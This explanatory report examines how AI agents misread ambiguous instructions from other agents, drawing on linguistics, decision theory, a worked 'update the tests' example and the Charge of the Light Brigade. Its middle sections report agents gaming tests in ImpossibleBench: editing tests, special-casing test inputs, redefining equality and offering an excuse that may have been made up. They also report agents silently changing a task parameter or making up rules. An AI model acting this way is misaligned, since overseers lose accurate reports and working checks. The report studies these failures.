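# Ambiguous instructions between agents: several readings of one message and the context that decides between them

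## How one instruction can have several readings, and how context selects one

The words of an instruction often fit more than one thing that the receiver could do. Each of these is a *reading*, and the one the sender had in mind is the *intended reading*. People who work together mostly don't notice the choice, because what they know about each other and the situation leaves only one reading that makes sense. AI agents face the same choice. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task using tools such as a search engine or a code editor, and many agents now pass parts of their work to other agents in ordinary English. A receiver in doubt can ask the sender a *clarification question*. A *silent misreading* occurs when the receiver acts on an unintended reading without telling the sender that there was a choice, and the sender may find out late or never.

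### Ambiguity, underspecification and vagueness

"Table the proposal" is *ambiguous*, meaning that it has two or more distinct readings. In British usage it means to bring the proposal up for discussion, and in American usage it means to put it aside. "Book a flight to Toronto" is *underspecified*. Its meaning is clear, but it omits a detail that the receiver needs in order to act, the day of the flight. "Review the contract thoroughly" is *vague* because "thoroughly" has no sharp boundary, so some reviews will be neither clearly thorough nor clearly not.

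The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Ambiguity* (2011) makes the same distinctions, with "bat" as an example of a word that is ambiguous but not vague and "is bald" as a phrase that is vague but not ambiguous. Someone with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who says they plan to visit "one of my sisters" hasn't specified which one, but the phrase has a single, clear meaning.

Linguists have tests for telling ambiguity from lack of detail. One is to assert and deny the same expression in a single sentence. "That bank isn't a bank" is awkward but can be true of a riverside. "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" is a contradiction, so "aunt" is not ambiguous, even though it leaves open her side of the family. By this test, a committee can have tabled a proposal and not tabled it, but it cannot have booked a flight and not booked one. Another test applies one occurrence of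 a word to two things. "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds like a joke, which suggests that "light" has two senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the tests work well in clear cases but need care in others. With enough stress on the last word, even "that man is tall but he's not tall" can avoid contradiction, though most theorists would not call "tall" ambiguous.

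Work on AI agents often calls all of this "ambiguity". People do the same in everyday English when they call "Jane's sister will come to visit" ambiguous because Jane has several sisters. Bach (1998), in *Ambiguity*, lists vagueness, unclarity, inexplicitness and indexicality as things people may confuse with ambiguity. Specialists also disagree on the labels. Many cognitive linguists use "vagueness" for what this report calls underspecification. The computer scientist Gomez Alvarez, in *Ambiguity*, found that the field has no uniform theory and that researchers tend to propose techniques for resolving ambiguity without specifying the commitments behind them.

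There is also a practical reason, which is that the differences don't matter when an agent has to choose an action. In each case, several actions fit the text and the sender wants one of them. Someone who orders filet mignon has not specified whether the meat should be cooked. The order is underspecified, not ambiguous, but a diner who gets the steak raw will still protest that this is not what he meant, while a customer at the butcher's will not. The differences matter again when someone repairs the instruction. An ambiguous instruction usually has a short list of readings, and a different word will exclude the wrong ones. An underspecified one needs a further fact, possibly from a very large range, and a vague one needs a threshold.

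### Where ambiguity enters an instruction

The most familiar source of ambiguity is a word with more than one sense. "Clear the notifications" may ask the receiver to delete them or, in an office that approves messages before they go out, to authorise them for sending. Customers get the messages only on the second reading. Related senses like these are harder to notice than unrelated ones, such as the two senses of "bat", and instructions are full of verbs like "clear". Saul Kripke suggested checking other languages, since some language should use unrelated words for the senses of a truly ambiguous word. German would use *löschen* for deleting the notifications and *freigeben* for approving them. The check is imperfect, since Croatian has separate words for a father's brother and a mother's brother, yet English "uncle" is not ambiguous.

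Sentence structure can also make an instruction ambiguous. "Email the suppliers with the overdue invoices" can mean to email the suppliers who have overdue invoices, or to email the suppliers and attach the invoices. The reader has to decide whether "with the overdue invoices" belongs to "suppliers" or to "email". Similarly, in "Notify Anna and Ben or Carla", the reader has to decide how to group the names. Logicians and programmers use brackets to show the grouping, but ordinary prose has no such convention.

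Even in simple sentences, it can be unclear what a word or phrase refers to. In "copy the folder to the archive and then delete it", "it" could be the original folder, the new copy or the archive. "The tests" could be the ones the sender has just mentioned, the ones in the open file, or every test in the project. "Use the same template" may mean that very file or another like it, and a receiver who gets this wrong may overwrite the original. Theorists dispute whether all such cases are ambiguities. "I" picks out a different person with each speaker, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes it as context-sensitive, with one meaning throughout. For a receiver who has to act, though, choosing a referent is choosing a reading, and a small difference in context can decide the choice. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if Liz was responding to the tickling, and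 Stanley if she was joining in.

Words such as "all", "every" and "not" create ambiguities of scope, that is, of how much of the sentence each word governs. Take "delete all files not used by every module" in a program with three modules. Suppose that all three use the settings file, two of them use a parser, and none uses an old log. If "not" governs "used by every module", the instruction covers any file that at least one module does without, so the parser and the log both go. If "every module" governs "not", it covers only files that every module does without, and the parser stays. With U(m, f) for "module m uses file f", the receiver deletes f on the wider reading when

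¬∀m U(m, f)

and on the narrower reading when

∀m ¬U(m, f).

A file that no module uses is also a file that not every module uses, so an agent following the wider reading deletes every file it would delete under the narrower one. Some linguists take such overlaps as a reason to doubt that these sentences are ambiguous. Pietroski and Hornstein (2002) argue that many apparent scope ambiguities are not ambiguities and prefer a pragmatic explanation of the several readings. Under either account, an agent that acts on the wider reading can delete a file that some modules still use, such as the parser.

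An instruction to several receivers can also be ambiguous. "The reviewers should write a report" may mean one joint report or one from each reviewer.

A receiver may understand what a sentence describes but not know its *force*, which is whether the sender means it as an order, a suggestion, a question or a statement. "You could add a cache" might be a polite order or an idea to consider. "The file should be in the archive" might be an instruction to put it there or a statement about where to find it. Wording helps somewhat. "Can you pass the salt?" works easily as a request and "Are you able to pass the salt?" hardly does, although the two have much the same content.

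### What the words mean and what the sender means

A sentence can be ambiguous without confusing anyone. For example, "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds" could mean that the same person crashes every 10 seconds, but no listener considers that reading. To explain how listeners settle on one reading, philosophers usually start from Paul Grice's distinction between what a sentence means and what a speaker means by it.

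Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, observed that what a speaker means by a sign on a particular occasion may differ from the sign's standard meaning, and he was inclined to think the speaker's meaning more basic. Roughly, on his account, a speaker means something by an utterance if he intends it to produce some effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. To show why recognition is essential, Grice imagines a greedy man whom he wants out of his room. If Grice throws a pound note out of the window, the man will go, but the throw does not *mean* anything in this sense, because greed will move the man whether or not he sees what Grice wants. If Grice points to the door, the man has to recognise what Grice wants. Like pointing, an instruction works because the receiver grasps what the sender wants done.

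According to Grice, we presume that a speaker means what people normally mean by the words, and we want a good reason before accepting anything else. If two or more readings are still possible, we use the context to ask which would be relevant to the other things the speaker is saying or doing, or would fit a purpose he obviously has. For example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. We can also ask the speaker afterwards, but Grice observes that in very difficult cases, such as a philosopher explaining an unclear passage in his own work, the answer is more like a decision about how to take the words than a memory. The sender of an instruction may likewise discover, when asked, that he had not decided which reading he meant.

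*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) uses an example to show how little words convey by themselves. From "He is in the grip of a vice", a hearer who knows English but nothing about the circumstances can gather that some male person or animal either cannot rid himself of a bad character trait or has part of his body stuck in a tool (British spelling uses "vice" for both). To know what the speaker *said*, the hearer also needs to know who "he" is, when the speaker spoke, and which sense of the phrase applies. Even then, the hearer may not know what the speaker *implied*. If a friend says of a new bank employee that "he hasn't been to prison yet", the hint that the man is open to temptation has to come from something other than the words.

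Grice thought that hearers infer such hints by assuming that the speaker is cooperating and that each remark serves the accepted purpose of the exchange. From this he derived maxims that include being relevant, avoiding ambiguity, and giving as much information as the exchange requires and no more. He compared the last of these to helping with a car repair, where someone who needs four screws expects his helper to hand him four, rather than two or six. How much information an instruction requires depends on what the receiver already has, so a sender who follows this maxim must always estimate what the receiver knows.

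### Common ground

A sender can safely leave out *common ground*, the things that sender and receiver both take for granted and know that they share. Stalnaker (2002), who believes the term goes back to Grice's lectures, describes it as the presumed background information shared by participants in a conversation. *Common Ground in Pragmatics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pictures it most simply as a glass container full of information, glass because everybody must have equal access to the contents. More formally, common ground is a set of possible worlds, the ways things might be given what the participants accept. Each new remark they accept rules out some of those worlds, and the next speaker can build on the result.

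Two people can both have a piece of information without it being common ground. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Ken and Maggy agree one morning in London to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must expect the meeting and also believe that they both expect it. *What is common ground?* gives Stalnaker's formal definition, which continues the series: all members of a group accept a proposition, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe this, and so on. For instructions, the first two levels matter most, because the receiver must have the information and the sender must correctly believe that the receiver has it.

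The psychologist Herbert Clark described two sources of common ground. Some of it is communal, so two accountants who have never met can each assume the other knows what a ledger is. The rest is personal, and people build it from what they have seen, done and said together.

Several kinds of context can help a receiver choose a reading. Suppose a manager tells a colleague across the desk to "clear the notifications", which could mean deleting them or approving them for sending. If the two were just complaining about the red badges on the office phone, the manager probably means deleting. If they can both see a queue of unsent messages on a screen, approving is more likely. It is also more likely if the colleague approves the week's messages every Friday at four and it is now Friday at four. And if the colleague knows that the manager wants customers to hear about a delay before the weekend,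 that alone is enough to choose approving, since deleting the messages would leave customers uninformed.

It is harder than it looks to establish whether people in such situations use what is *common* or whatever they happen to know. According to *Unconfounding Common Ground*, an experiment shows an effect of common ground only if it keeps the information constant and varies only whether it is common, and researchers have often overlooked this.

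### Why leaving things out is efficient

Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, argue that an efficient language will look ambiguous when its words are examined without their context. Where context is informative about meaning, words that spelled out the same information would be redundant, so an efficient language leaves them out. The paper disputes the view that ambiguity is a defect. Grice's advice to avoid ambiguity makes it sound like one, and Noam Chomsky has cited ambiguity as a sign that language is not well designed for preventing misunderstanding.

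The argument uses Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Let P(m) be the probability that the speaker intends meaning m. A listener with no context faces an uncertainty of

H[M] = −Σ P(m) log P(m).

With logarithms to base 2, two equally likely meanings give exactly one bit. Now let C stand for the context, which here covers the preceding discourse, the situation and knowledge of the world. The average uncertainty that remains once the listener takes the context into account is

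H[M|C] = −Σ P(c) Σ P(m|c) log P(m|c),

where the outer sum runs over contexts c and the inner one over meanings m. If context carries any information about meaning, then H[M] > H[M|C]. Suppose it always makes one of the two meanings 90 per cent likely: the uncertainty falls from one bit to about 0.47, and the words need to carry only that remainder. An efficient language transmits H[M|C] bits and no more. But Claude Shannon proved that nobody can remove H[M] bits of uncertainty with a shorter message without risking error. So an efficient message cannot reliably identify its own meaning for a reader who has nothing except the message.

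A second argument is that ambiguity saves speakers effort. A run in a stocking and a run in baseball seldom come up in the same conversation, so speakers can use one short word for both instead of adding a longer one. If this shapes languages, the easiest words should have the most meanings. Piantadosi and colleagues tested this prediction in a lexical database with more than 65,000 English sound-forms and over 270,000 each for German and Dutch. Shorter and more frequent forms had more meanings in all three languages. The results for syllables were less consistent, with length having the opposite of the predicted effect in German. Because the three languages are related, the researchers also want evidence from a wider range of languages before anyone generalises.

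In *Language is only used for communication*, the linguist Svenonius objects that they have misunderstood Chomsky, who uses "language" to mean a human capacity for structured symbolic computation. If Svenonius is right, their paper fails as a reply to Chomsky, but the inequality between the two entropies does not depend on what language evolved for.

Piantadosi and colleagues argue that ambiguity is efficient only if speaker and listener have the same or very similar coding schemes and the same ability to use context to narrow down the meanings. They also acknowledge that a language would be a bad one if it left out information that the context does not supply. They cite work by Juba and colleagues (2011) in which ambiguity still helps compression when the two sides' expectations differ within bounds. A receiver who lacks the context altogether faces H[M] bits of uncertainty about the meaning,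 but the sender made the message just long enough to remove H[M|C], the uncertainty that remains once the context is known. The receiver has to guess the other H[M] − H[M|C] bits, which the context was supposed to supply.

Piantadosi and colleagues recognize misunderstanding as a drawback of ambiguity, but consider it rare enough to ignore as an approximation. That is plausible for everyday talk, but everyday talk gives senders little practice in spotting ambiguity. In experiments by Ferreira, Slevc and Rogers (2005), speakers distinguished two objects of the same kind, saying "small bat" when a large bat was also present, but they were much less likely to distinguish two senses of a word by saying "baseball bat" when the other bat was the animal. People do make an extra effort to be clear when they know the channel is poor. Pilots, for example, say "Bravo" instead of "B" because similar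 letter names are easy to confuse over a noisy line.

### When the receiver is a subagent

Two colleagues in one office nearly meet the conditions of the efficiency argument, but language-model agents often don't. A language model works from its general knowledge from training and its *context window*, the text it can take into account when it produces its next output. In a common arrangement, a *delegating agent* (also called an orchestrator, lead agent or manager) deals with the user, splits the task and writes an instruction for each part. A *subagent*, or executor, receives one of these instructions and carries it out. The *hand-off* is the passing of the task, with any accompanying text.

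The subagent often starts with an empty context window. Apart from standing instructions from its developers and descriptions of its tools, it then has only the delegating agent's message. The delegating agent may have had an hour of conversation in which the user explained the purpose, rejected two approaches and settled what "the tests" refers to. The subagent gets none of this unless the message includes it or the software passes it on. It can see only the files and pages that it opens with its tools. It knows from training how offices and programmers generally work, but not the particular habits of this team. It can infer the user's aim only as far as the message reveals it. In Clark's terms, the two agents have a great deal of communal common ground and almost no personal common ground. Engineers at the AI companies Anthropic and Cognition have described real delegations that went wrong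 because the agents lacked personal common ground.

The effect of context is clearest when both agents run on the same model. They have the same vocabulary and habits of inference, so they meet the requirement for a shared coding scheme better than any two people could, but their context (C) differs. An instruction that is complete when read with the conversation it came from can have three readings for an identical model that sees only the instruction, and nothing in the instruction shows that anything is missing.

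Some systems help a subagent interpret an ambiguous instruction by copying the whole history to it, which takes up space in its context window and costs money. Others let it send a question back, which delays the work. Without either, the subagent will usually choose a reading and proceed. Its report may not show which reading it chose. For example, "notifications cleared" is accurate whether the subagent deleted the messages or sent them to every customer.

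## "Update the tests": a worked example

Suppose a team maintains a billing program with a function that rounds amounts to whole euros. The function used to round every half upwards, so 0.50 became 1, 2.50 became 3 and 4.50 became 5. This slowly inflated the totals, so the team changed the function to round halves to the nearest even number, which gives 0, 2 and 4. A test is a short piece of code that runs a function on a known input and compares the result with an expected value. Three of the team's tests still have 1, 3 and 5 as their expected values, so they fail.

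The repository, where the team keeps its code and the history of changes, also shows that a colleague has been moving the tests to a new framework, the software that runs them. So far 35 of the 60 test files have been moved, and the rounding tests are among the 25 that remain. Someone has left a note in the repository asking for the move to be finished.

A user discusses the rounding change with a delegating agent, mentions the three failures and adds that the colleague will finish the framework move next week. The delegating agent then sends a subagent the message "Update the tests." The subagent has this message and the repository, but not the conversation.

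### What the subagent would do under each reading

Reading A is to change the expected values. The subagent opens the file with the rounding tests and replaces 1, 3 and 5 with 0, 2 and 4. It changes three lines, and the whole test suite passes.

Reading B is to add tests for the new rule. No test in the repository covers negative amounts, for instance, so the subagent adds one that expects −2.50 to become −2. It assumes the three failing tests are left over from the old rule and deletes them, and the suite then passes.

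Reading C is to finish the framework move. The subagent rewrites 25 files and corrects the expected values in the three rounding tests, which would otherwise fail in the new framework too. The suite passes here as well, but the sender now has 25 changed files to review, and any check the subagent dropped while rewriting will be hard to spot. Next week the colleague will find the job done, possibly in a different style from the first 35 files.

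The wording allows all three readings because "update" can mean correct, extend or modernise, and "the tests" can mean the three failing tests, the tests for the rounding function or all 60 files.

### Putting numbers on the readings

To choose between the readings, a receiver can consider how likely the sender is to want each of them, and how likely a sender who wanted it would be to use these words. Bayes' rule combines the two:

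P(reading | words, context) ∝ P(words | reading, context) × P(reading | context)

The last term, the *prior*, is the probability of a reading before the receiver considers the wording. The middle term, the *likelihood*, is the probability that a sender with that reading in mind would choose these words. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The receiver multiplies the two terms for each reading, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1.

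Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, used this rule to predict how people interpret a single word. Participants saw a small set of objects and bet on which one a speaker meant by a word such as "blue". To measure the prior, Frank and Goodman asked a second group to bet on what a speaker meant by a word the group didn't know, which showed how much each object stood out regardless of the word. For the likelihood, they assumed that speakers prefer specific words, and gave a word that fits one object twice the weight of a word that fits two. The second group's bets correlated only weakly with the first group's (r = 0.19), but the product of prior and likelihood correlated with the first group's bets at r = 0.99, or 0.87 without the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100 per cent.

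Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, call this family of models *rational speech act* models. In their example, a speaker's friend is one of three people. One wears a hat and glasses, one wears only glasses, and one wears neither. The speaker can say only "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat". A listener who took "glasses" literally couldn't tell which of the two people with glasses was meant. A cleverer listener reasons that a speaker whose friend had the hat would probably have mentioned it, because only one person has a hat. In the model, the speaker chooses words in proportion to exp(αU), where U is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener would assign to the right person, and α measures how reliably the speaker picks the most helpful words. With α = 1, a speaker whose friend has both items says "glasses" one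 time in three, and a speaker whose friend has only glasses always says it. If all three people are equally likely beforehand, the cleverer listener who hears "glasses" should assign a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3), or 75 per cent, to the person with only glasses.

Now take the subagent. To keep the sum simple, suppose that the sender would be equally likely to write "update the tests" under each reading. The likelihood then cancels out and the prior decides. These probabilities are invented:

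| Reading | With the sender's context | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| A: change the expected values | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| B: add tests for the new rule | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| C: finish the framework move | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Someone who heard the conversation knows about the three failures and that the colleague will handle the framework, so A is the obvious reading. The subagent has only the repository, where the most conspicuous unfinished job is the framework move, so it picks C, although the sender meant A. Frank and Goodman intended their prior to capture common ground, but the subagent has to rely on what stands out in the files.

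A receiver can recover some of the loss by thinking harder about the wording. A sender who wanted C could have written the much clearer "finish the framework move". If the subagent estimates that such a sender would write "update the tests" only half as often as one who wanted A or B, the products become 0.30, 0.25 and 0.225. Dividing by their sum gives about 0.39 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.29 for C, so A leads, but not by enough to act on comfortably. The inference also assumes a careful sender. Goodman and Frank note that their models describe what listeners assume about speakers, perhaps optimistically, and that real speakers are often egocentric and prone to error.

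### When the receiver should ask

A clarification question takes time and attention. If the receiver acts at once on the most probable reading, it is wrong with probability (1 − highest probability), so its expected loss is that figure times the cost of a wrong action. If it asks, and the answer settles the matter, it loses only the cost of the question. It should therefore ask when

(1 − highest probability) × cost of a wrong action > cost of a question.

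Suppose a wrong action has a loss of 5 and a question has a loss of 1. For the subagent without the conversation, the expected loss from acting is 0.55 × 5 = 2.75, which is more than 1, so it should ask. For an agent with the sender's context, it is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, so that agent should act without asking. With these losses, an agent should act only if its most likely reading has a probability above 0.8. If a wrong action had a loss of 50, the threshold would be 0.98, and even the agent with the sender's context should ask.

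The rule is a special case of the value of information, a standard idea in decision theory. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language-model agents in *Value of Information*. Their agent estimates how well it will do if it acts now and how well it will do, on average, after hearing the answer to a question. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. They prefer this to a fixed confidence level below which an agent always asks, because people have to retune such a level for every task. An agent can be as unsure about the animal in a guessing game as about a patient's illness, but the diagnosis deserves more questions. In their experiments on these two tasks, flights and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026)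 traces the underlying idea to Horvitz's principles for user interfaces, which predate language-model agents and recommend using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties while considering the burden it adds.

The simple rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they seldom are. Suppose that doing A when the sender wanted B or C has a loss of only 1, because the sender can ask for the rest, while every other mistake still has a loss of 5. Without the conversation, A has an expected loss of 0.70 × 1 = 0.70. That is less than the loss from asking a question and far less than the 2.75 for C. The subagent should change the three values without asking, even though it thinks C is more probable. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include later corrections in the calculation and find that asking first often doesn't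 help when the user can easily correct the assistant afterwards. Later correction only works if the user notices the mistake.

The rule also relies on the receiver's probabilities being accurate. Suppose the subagent reads the note about the framework and becomes 90 per cent sure of C. It calculates an expected loss of 0.10 × 5 = 0.5, which is less than 1, and acts. It has applied the rule correctly but silently misread the message. On the sender's figures, C has a probability of only 0.05, so the expected loss is 0.95 × 5 = 4.75, more than nine times what the subagent calculated.

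Language models seem prone to this kind of overconfidence. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that models given an underspecified query often commit to one interpretation and confidently give a wrong answer. When told to clarify, they asked about every query or asked questions too vague to be useful. More reasoning may not help either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort rose.

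It is also unsafe to run the agent several times and trust the answer if the runs agree. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) examined cases in which coding agents repeatedly produced a wrong fix without any sign of trouble, and found that a model's wrong fixes for a given task were nearly identical. Five runs that agree may therefore all share the same misreading. Using a different model is a somewhat better check, because 16 tasks in that study misled only one of the four models, though several misled at least three.

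### Why the error can stay hidden

After the subagent has acted on C, the sender has two pieces of evidence, the test suite and the subagent's report. The suite passes, as it would under A or B. The subagent reports "tests updated", which is true under every reading, but the sender has the conversation in mind and takes it to mean A. Even a sender who checks the three failures that prompted the request will find them gone.

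A passing suite shows only that the code and the tests agree. That is useful evidence about the code when the tests stay fixed, but here the subagent's job was to change the tests. The list of changed files would make the misreading obvious, because A changes one file and C changes 25. But a delegating agent that reads only the report won't see the list, and by the time the colleague sees it, other work may depend on the new files.

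*Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026) describes a similar case, in a comparison of two coding agents on simulated data from a gravitational-wave detector. Both agents had to draw signals with "SNR in [7,50]", where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, or how far a signal stands out from the background. Codex used the range as written and recorded one missed signal, at 7.97. Claude Code raised the lower limit to 8, the detection threshold, without saying so, and recorded no misses. Neither agent mentioned that there was a choice. The researchers had wanted to test the region around the threshold, so the better-looking output came from the agent that departed from the instruction.

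*Ambig-DS* (2026) gives an idea of how often agents fail in this way. Each of its data-science tasks has a full version and one that omits how the result will be scored. On the incomplete version, 16 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on the model, ended in a silent failure, meaning that the agent submitted valid output that suited the intended goal badly, without acknowledging the gap or asking about it. Some agents optimised for a plausible but unintended goal. In one task, the scoring called for a ranking by probability and the agent gave yes-or-no answers. Others made only a token effort, such as submitting the same prediction for every case.

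### Misreadings and deliberate shortcuts

An agent can also understand an instruction and do something else. Suppose the subagent knows that the sender wants correct expected values, but deletes the three failing tests because that is the quickest way to make the suite pass. A clearer message might not have prevented this shortcut.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to catch agents that break the rules to pass tests. They took programming tasks from LiveCodeBench (self-contained coding problems) and SWE-bench (issues from real software projects) and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. In one task, a correct function returns 2 for a certain input, but the altered test requires 3. Other tasks contain two tests that require different results for the same input. The researchers instructed agents to prioritize the specification and leave the tests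 unchanged. An agent can therefore pass only by violating the specification, so the ideal pass rate is zero.

The models, all from 2025, often passed. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9 per cent of the LiveCodeBench problems with one altered value. Some agents edited the tests despite the ban. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected value, or that counted how often the test had called it and changed its answer to match. One solution by GPT-5 redefined equality so that a value counted as equal to any piece of text.

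Zhong and colleagues call every such pass cheating, but some of their results suggest that unclear instructions contribute. They tried four wordings on the LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests. The loosest instruction was to follow the specification and pass all tests, which was impossible, and it didn't specify which took priority. GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, passed more than 85 per cent of the time. The strictest instruction was to stop and explain if the tests conflicted with the specification, and the rates fell to 1 per cent for GPT-5 and 33 per cent for o3. An agent given the loose wording might sincerely have taken the tests as the authority, but that excuse is much weaker for the 33 per cent that o3 still passed under the strict wording.

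Giving the models an option to stop and flag the problem for a human cut GPT-5's rate on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests from 54 to 9 per cent, and o3's from 49 to 12. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

These experiments show with certainty that an agent violated the specification, but they may not show why. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make database software use the new names of two settings instead of the outdated ones. The altered test required the outdated name to take precedence if both were present. The agent wrote the code that way and said it was preserving backward compatibility. A second model, which was checking for cheating, accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

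The finished change often doesn't show which cause was behind it, because both can produce the same code. If the subagent deletes the three rounding tests, it may have followed reading B and judged them obsolete, or it may have wanted them out of the way. Changing 1, 3 and 5 to 0, 2 and 4 is what the sender wants if the team changed the rounding rule on purpose, but it is a cheat that hides a bug if the rule changed by accident.

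The right fix depends on whether the agent misread the instruction or took a shortcut. One way to investigate is to repeat the task with the intended reading spelled out, which should eliminate a misreading, though a tendency to take shortcuts may well persist. To prevent shortcuts, Zhong and colleagues recommend hiding the tests from the agent or making them read-only, but neither is possible when the agent has been told to update them.

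### Does the agent serve the outcome behind the instruction?

An instruction can have one clear reading and still not get the sender what they need. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment, but the request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the reply was lost. An agent that does exactly as asked will charge customers twice. The researchers argue that an agent should treat the instruction as evidence of what the owner needs and look for the rest of the evidence in the project.

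In 100 recorded conversations between users and coding agents, 56 per cent of the opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. Human annotators judged that an agent could have inferred 52 per cent of the useful later requirements from what was already there.

Liu and colleagues then built a benchmark, TiGanEval, with 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each task has five requirements that a program can check, and an agent can discover all five from the files, the records or experiments it is free to run. The opening instruction never covers more than two of the five, and in 39 per cent of tasks it covers none. It may also give the wrong cause for the problem. A language model plays the owner, who knows only part of what the task requires. The agent can make up to four submissions, and when one falls short, the owner describes a consequence, such as a double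 charge.

In the Literal condition, the agent gets an incomplete instruction, and its standing orders are to carry out the explicit requests and infer nothing beyond them. In Partial, the instruction is the same, but the standing orders describe the owner's messages as evidence and tell the agent to investigate. Full uses the same standing orders as Partial, but the instruction states all five requirements. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which an agent met all five, for the eight models that Liu and colleagues class as frontier.

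| Model | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, by the fourth | Full, first submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 60.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
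| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 82.8 |

The first-submission success rate drops by 53 to 67 points from Full to Partial. This all-or-nothing measure exaggerates the drop because an agent that meets four out of five requirements counts as a failure. The average share of requirements met falls by 23 to 43 points, which is still a lot for agents that could do most of the work when the requirements were written down. Four smaller models did so badly even with full instructions that their results provide little evidence about the effect of partial instructions.

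Liu and colleagues had three of the models investigate and write a plan before they could edit anything, but none succeeded more often. The agents tended to stop exploring too early and then carry out a plan that covered only part of the task.

An audit of 100 failed Partial runs found that in 72, the agent had mishandled evidence available in the project. In 25, the agent made up a rule instead of using the one the project documents, and defended it from one submission to the next. In 21, it ran a check that printed the violation but never acted on it. In 11, it fixed the reported symptom without satisfying the underlying rule.

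In one task, three models used the same instruction differently. The owner, Marek, wants a nightly check that his services still match their declared configuration, and he complains of false alarms when the settings come back in a different order. His message states only one of the task's five requirements, that reordered settings not trigger an alarm. Kimi-K3 worked out two more from the records and met three at its first submission. GPT-5.6-Luna first met only the stated one, then used Marek's complaints to meet all five by its fourth submission. GPT-5.6-Sol met two at first and never met more. Under the Literal orders, Luna met none, because even the stated requirement depended on a detail in the project's files.

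The rule for when to ask is little help in these tasks because it assumes that the answer settles the matter. The simulated owner often doesn't know and tells the agent to find out from the project. The agent can then look for the answer in the files, as the subagent with the tests could have done. In the history of changes, it would have seen that someone had deliberately altered the rounding rule that day, just before three tests began to fail. That should make it consider A much more likely.

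But a receiver that looks for the purpose behind an instruction can also overreach. A subagent that rewrites 25 files because the owner seems to want a new framework is also treating "update the tests" as evidence of a purpose. TiGanEval's scores count how many of the owner's requirements an agent meets. They don't separately measure unwanted work, so they can't show whether agents that infer more also overreach more often.

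## Human senders who did not see the ambiguity: Balaclava and a laboratory test

On 25 October 1854, during the Crimean War, a British cavalry brigade attacked the wrong guns. The commander-in-chief, Lord Raglan, had written an order about guns that were visible to him but not to the cavalry commander. The charge is probably the best-known case of a misread instruction, though historians still argue about how much the wording was to blame. Psychologists have since tested how well people judge their own clarity. In one experiment from 2002, speakers read out sentences that they knew to be ambiguous.

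### Raglan's order and Lucan's view

The British and their allies were besieging Sevastopol and got their supplies from the port of Balaclava. Early that day, Russian troops captured several redoubts (small forts) containing British naval guns on the Causeway Heights, a low ridge between two valleys outside the port. Raglan was watching from higher ground and, according to History Revealed's *The Charge of the Light Brigade*, thought that the Russians were preparing to retreat and would haul the guns away. He was keen to match his mentor, the Duke of Wellington, who had never lost a gun.

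Raglan had already sent three orders to Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry. In the third, he told Lucan to advance and take any opportunity to recover the heights, with infantry in support. Lucan moved his two brigades into position and waited for the infantry, which was late. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, Raglan was extremely agitated by the delay because he was certain that a cavalry advance would make the Russians leave the redoubts.

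At about 10.40 Raglan dictated a fourth order to his quartermaster-general, Richard Airey. According to the National Army Museum's text, Raglan wished the cavalry to "advance rapidly to the front", "follow the enemy" and "try to prevent ...". Horse artillery could go with them, French cavalry was on their left, and the order was "Immediate".

Raglan could see the captured guns, so to him "the guns" needed no explanation. Lucan, in the valley, could see neither those guns nor anyone removing them. According to the museum, the cavalry commanders could see only a Russian battery at the end of a heavily defended valley. "The front" was unclear too. Raglan meant the heights, but to someone in the valley it could just as well mean straight ahead.

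Lucan had some evidence for the intended reading. The Russian battery was in position and ready to fire, so nobody was carrying its guns away. "Follow the enemy" also suggests an enemy on the move, although some versions of the order, such as the one in The History Herald, omit those words. The best evidence was the third order. If Lucan had read the fourth as a continuation of it, "the front" would have been the heights and "the guns" the ones captured there. Raglan presumably thought of the two orders as one plan, but in the fourth he mentioned neither the heights nor the third order. Writing "the guns captured in the redoubts" would have excluded the battery.

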